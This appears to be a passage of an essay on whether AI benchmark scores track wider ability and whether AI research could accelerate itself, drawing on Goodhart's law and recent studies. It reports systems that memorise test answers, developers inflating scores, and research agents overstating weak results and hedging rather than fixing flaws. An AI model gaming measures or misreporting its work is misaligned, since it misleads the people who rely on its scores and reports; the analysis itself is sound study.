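A treatment may affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. For example, a drug can steady the heartbeat and also damage the heart. Fine-tuning can likewise improve a model's mathematics while teaching it patterns that make its other answers worse.

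The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. If damage to the heart causes both the irregular beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the damage untouched. In AI models, size may cause both higher test scores and better performance on other tasks. If so, raising the scores by other means would not improve performance on those tasks.

A third problem is that a surrogate can improve on average while survival gets worse. This could happen if a drug improved the surrogate in nine patients whose survival didn't depend on it and worsened it in a tenth whose survival did.

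A correlation among patients is therefore not enough, so researchers also compare whole randomised trials, plotting each trial's change in the surrogate against its change in the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* considers this the most suitable method for drug approval decisions. If the trials with the largest improvements in the surrogate also have the largest improvements in survival, researchers have some reason to trust the surrogate for the next drug. A German institute publishes cutoffs for how strong this relation should be, though the exact values are arbitrary.

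*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that many surrogates that work for comparing patients fail for comparing treatments. Correlations between benchmark scores across AI models are like correlations across patients. To do the equivalent of comparing treatments, researchers would raise a reasoning score in many ways and check whether the methods that raise it most also bring the largest gains elsewhere.

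### Goodhart's law

AI developers also work directly to raise the scores they publish, which can weaken the link between a score and what it is supposed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

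In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be better than average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best player. This weakens the link without breaking it. A forecaster can allow for it by expecting the highest scorers to be closer to average in *g* than in their scores, as in the earlier equation for matrix scores.

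The extremal variant is harder to predict. A relation that holds in the ordinary range may not hold far outside it, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure. The correlations found among people could fail in this way far above the human range.

In the causal variant, trying to raise the measure changes what made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in test-taking. The students' scores on two tests rise, but scores on one probably become a poorer guide to scores on the other, even if the students are no worse off.

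In the adversarial variant, someone exploits a measure because their goals differ from those of the people who rely on it. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it. A company that wins customers with a high reasoning score has a similar reason to raise the score in the easiest way, whether or not its models improve at anything else.

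*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure has very large errors. Suppose 25 systems can each solve at least 80 percent of a test, but not all of it, with an average of 85 percent. Five others can solve only 50 percent but have memorised every answer, so they score 100. A buyer who picks at random from all 30 gets an average ability of about 79 percent, while one who insists on a perfect score gets 50 percent.

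### Five ways the link could fail

Suppose a company chooses 100 tasks related to reasoning and 100 unrelated ones, then builds four systems that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a reasoning scale with no maximum. The table shows how many of these tasks each system might do as well as a professional.

| Result | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The link holds | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40, 80 |
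| No gain | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| A confined gain | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| A gain that stops | 10, 20, 25, 25 | 10, 20, 25, 25 |
| A gain too slow to matter | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| A loss | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 |

If a higher score brings no gain outside the test, the score measures only skill at the test. This would defeat any argument that infers an intelligence explosion from rising scores, if it held for every method of raising the score. If it held for only one, such as training on leaked questions, it would discredit only that method.

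If the gains were confined to some abilities, the claim that general intelligence is growing would fail, but an explosion in those abilities would still be possible. Its importance would depend on which abilities had improved. An explosion in grid puzzles and simple games would matter to hardly anyone, but one in mathematics and programming could change the world even if the systems stayed bad at managing people.

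To show that a gain has stopped, researchers would need to find that higher-scoring systems do no better on tasks with plenty of room to improve. The effect on the argument depends on where the gain stops. If it stops near the level of an able human, there will be no superintelligence, however high the score goes. If it stops far above every human, the argument loses only its claim that growth continues without limit.

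If wider competence rose with test scores but too slowly to matter, the gain would still meet Chalmers's looser standard, but the claim of accelerating growth would fail, as in the earlier logarithmic example. The sign would be that each equal gain in wider competence takes another doubling of the score, and the doublings don't come any faster.

Even a proportional gain could come too slowly if each round of improvement took a long time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates this delay from how much a more capable system helps later research and how quickly further improvements become harder.

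A loss is the easiest failure to demonstrate, because testing one model before and after training is enough. The fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-14B-Base may be an example. One clear case disproves strict tracking, which allows no exceptions. But it doesn't defeat the explosion argument if another method raises both the score and general intelligence, since developers can use that method instead. The argument would be defeated if every known method caused losses at higher and higher scores.

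### What would not count

An isolated mistake doesn't show that the link has failed, even if no person would make it. The link concerns performance across many tasks, and a system could improve at 190 out of 200 while still failing absurdly at the other ten. But if such mistakes made the system useless for most work, they would also lower its scores on ordinary tasks, and those lower scores would count against the link.

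A system that never designs a better successor doesn't refute the link either. Most people couldn't design an AI system, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The system may also have too little computing power, or its owners may not let it try. Chalmers treats such circumstances as a separate obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Repeated failures by high-scoring systems that tried with enough resources would be more serious, because they would cast doubt on the premise that systems with higher scores are better at designing systems that score higher still.

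Small effects on the economy are also weak evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This may mean that AI systems lack important abilities, or that firms had barely begun to use the abilities these systems have.

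### A test fixed in advance

The link assumption would be much easier to assess if researchers wrote down their predictions before anyone raised the score. A test might work like this:

1. Researchers choose a reasoning score and a wide range of other tasks. They draw the tasks at random from a list of what people do, so that nobody can pick tasks that current systems find especially easy or hard, and keep them secret.
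2. Supporters of the link predict how much performance on these tasks will improve for a given gain in the score. Critics state what result would change their minds.
3. Developers make many copies of one model and raise the score in several ways, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics, practice at games and fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. Other copies get the same amount of training on something that shouldn't improve reasoning.
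4. Every copy attempts the tasks before and after training, with the same software and computing power. Experts judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.
5. Researchers plot the change in the score against the change on the other tasks, with one point for each training method.

The copies trained on something else serve the same purpose as an active control group in a study of memory training. If they improve as much as the copies trained on reasoning, better reasoning did not cause the improvement.

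The test would need many tasks. Suppose a copy completes 50 percent of them before training and 57 percent afterwards. If we treat the two results as independent, chance alone would often produce a difference that large with 100 tasks, but rarely with 1,000.

Supporters of loose tracking claim only that some score is high enough, so they can answer every disappointing result by saying that the score needs to be higher still. To make their claim testable, they would also have to name the score. They might predict, for example, that any system scoring above 500 will do at least 90 of 100 unrelated tasks as well as a professional.

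Developers could repeat the test on more capable models to see whether the gain stops or slows. Larger networks would need a separate comparison, because enlarging a finished model is harder than training it further. Even a perfect result would cover only the scores reached by then, and the explosion argument would still have to extrapolate to higher ones.

### An explosion in AI research alone

The strongest reply to this is that an intelligence explosion doesn't require general intelligence to grow, only the ability to do AI research. Systems that are good at AI research will build systems that are better at it, even if none of them can write a novel or run a hospital. In Chalmers's terms, AI research ability replaces the test score as the quantity that amplifies itself.

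Cunningham and colleagues work out when this could happen. Their model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same level of capability with less computing power. Capability is what the resulting systems can do, including helping to find further improvements. The researchers describe each influence with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Progress keeps accelerating, without more people or computing power, if

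*a* + *bc* > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate falls as the easy improvements run out. If *b* rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2, and growth speeds up.

This formula doesn't require general intelligence. The capability in it can be narrow, as long as it includes whatever helps to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore support the defenders' reply on this point. A system could fail most of the unrelated tasks in the test above and still contribute to an explosion in AI research.

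However, AI may speed up only some kinds of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power. If AI systems make one of them need only a thousandth as much, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think uneven help from AI is likely to cause them. Someone who measured only the improved process might think an explosion had begun.

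A shortage of computing power could also end the growth. Most progress in algorithms so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help at all until developers have enough computing power to use them. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies were planning large runs, in which case the pattern could change if computing power became scarce.

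### Engineering and open-ended research

Whether current systems can do AI research depends heavily on the kind of research. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have beaten experts at some problems where a program can score every attempt, such as training a small language model more efficiently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no such score.

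They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

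The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their AI budget. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research design.

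Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But GPT-5.6 Sol, working with OpenAI's software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the two questions, so the model or software probably doesn't explain the result. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

These results raise the original problem on a smaller scale. A benchmark of AI research tasks is a proxy for the ability to do AI research, and a high score may show only that a system can improve a number that a program calculates. Conference acceptance is also an unreliable measure. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company could then report only the acceptances.

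A defender can answer that AI progress may need more engineering than original ideas. If agents do all the routine work, human researchers can spend their time choosing questions and judging results. That would speed up research, but people would then limit its pace, and progress could not keep accelerating without more researchers.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to become self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. On these assumptions, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

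They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

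Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The same calculation with those figures gives only 2 to 4 percent per point.

But the threshold itself is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that figure, the same equation gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which the estimate based on Anthropic's staff would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. If effort had grown fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, it would be about 23 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have been growing faster than the main calculation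 assumes.

AI also seems to be helping research more. In an Anthropic study of decisions that come up in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Anthropic also reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since engineers can produce more code without making better discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so in the near future.

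### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI research did accelerate by itself, wider abilities might not. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, they accelerate only if better algorithms continue to help them enough. Suppose *a* + *bc* is 1.2, so that research is speeding up. If every 1 percent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of wider abilities with respect to efficiency by 0.3 percent, the total for those abilities is 0.9, and they continue to improve but at a falling rate.

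This could happen if wider abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. A program can check millions of attempted proofs in a day, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a school reform has worked. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this mainly in areas such as software, mathematics and games, where a program can check the answers.

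A defender can appeal to Chalmers's suggestion that good designers need not have the abilities they build into other systems. AI systems with narrow research skills might discover how to make a system that learns new tasks from very little experience, and that system could then acquire the abilities they lack. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar possibility. An explosion in AI research would then spread to general intelligence, but only if the narrow systems could make this discovery. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did worst at the kind of open-ended work it would probably require.
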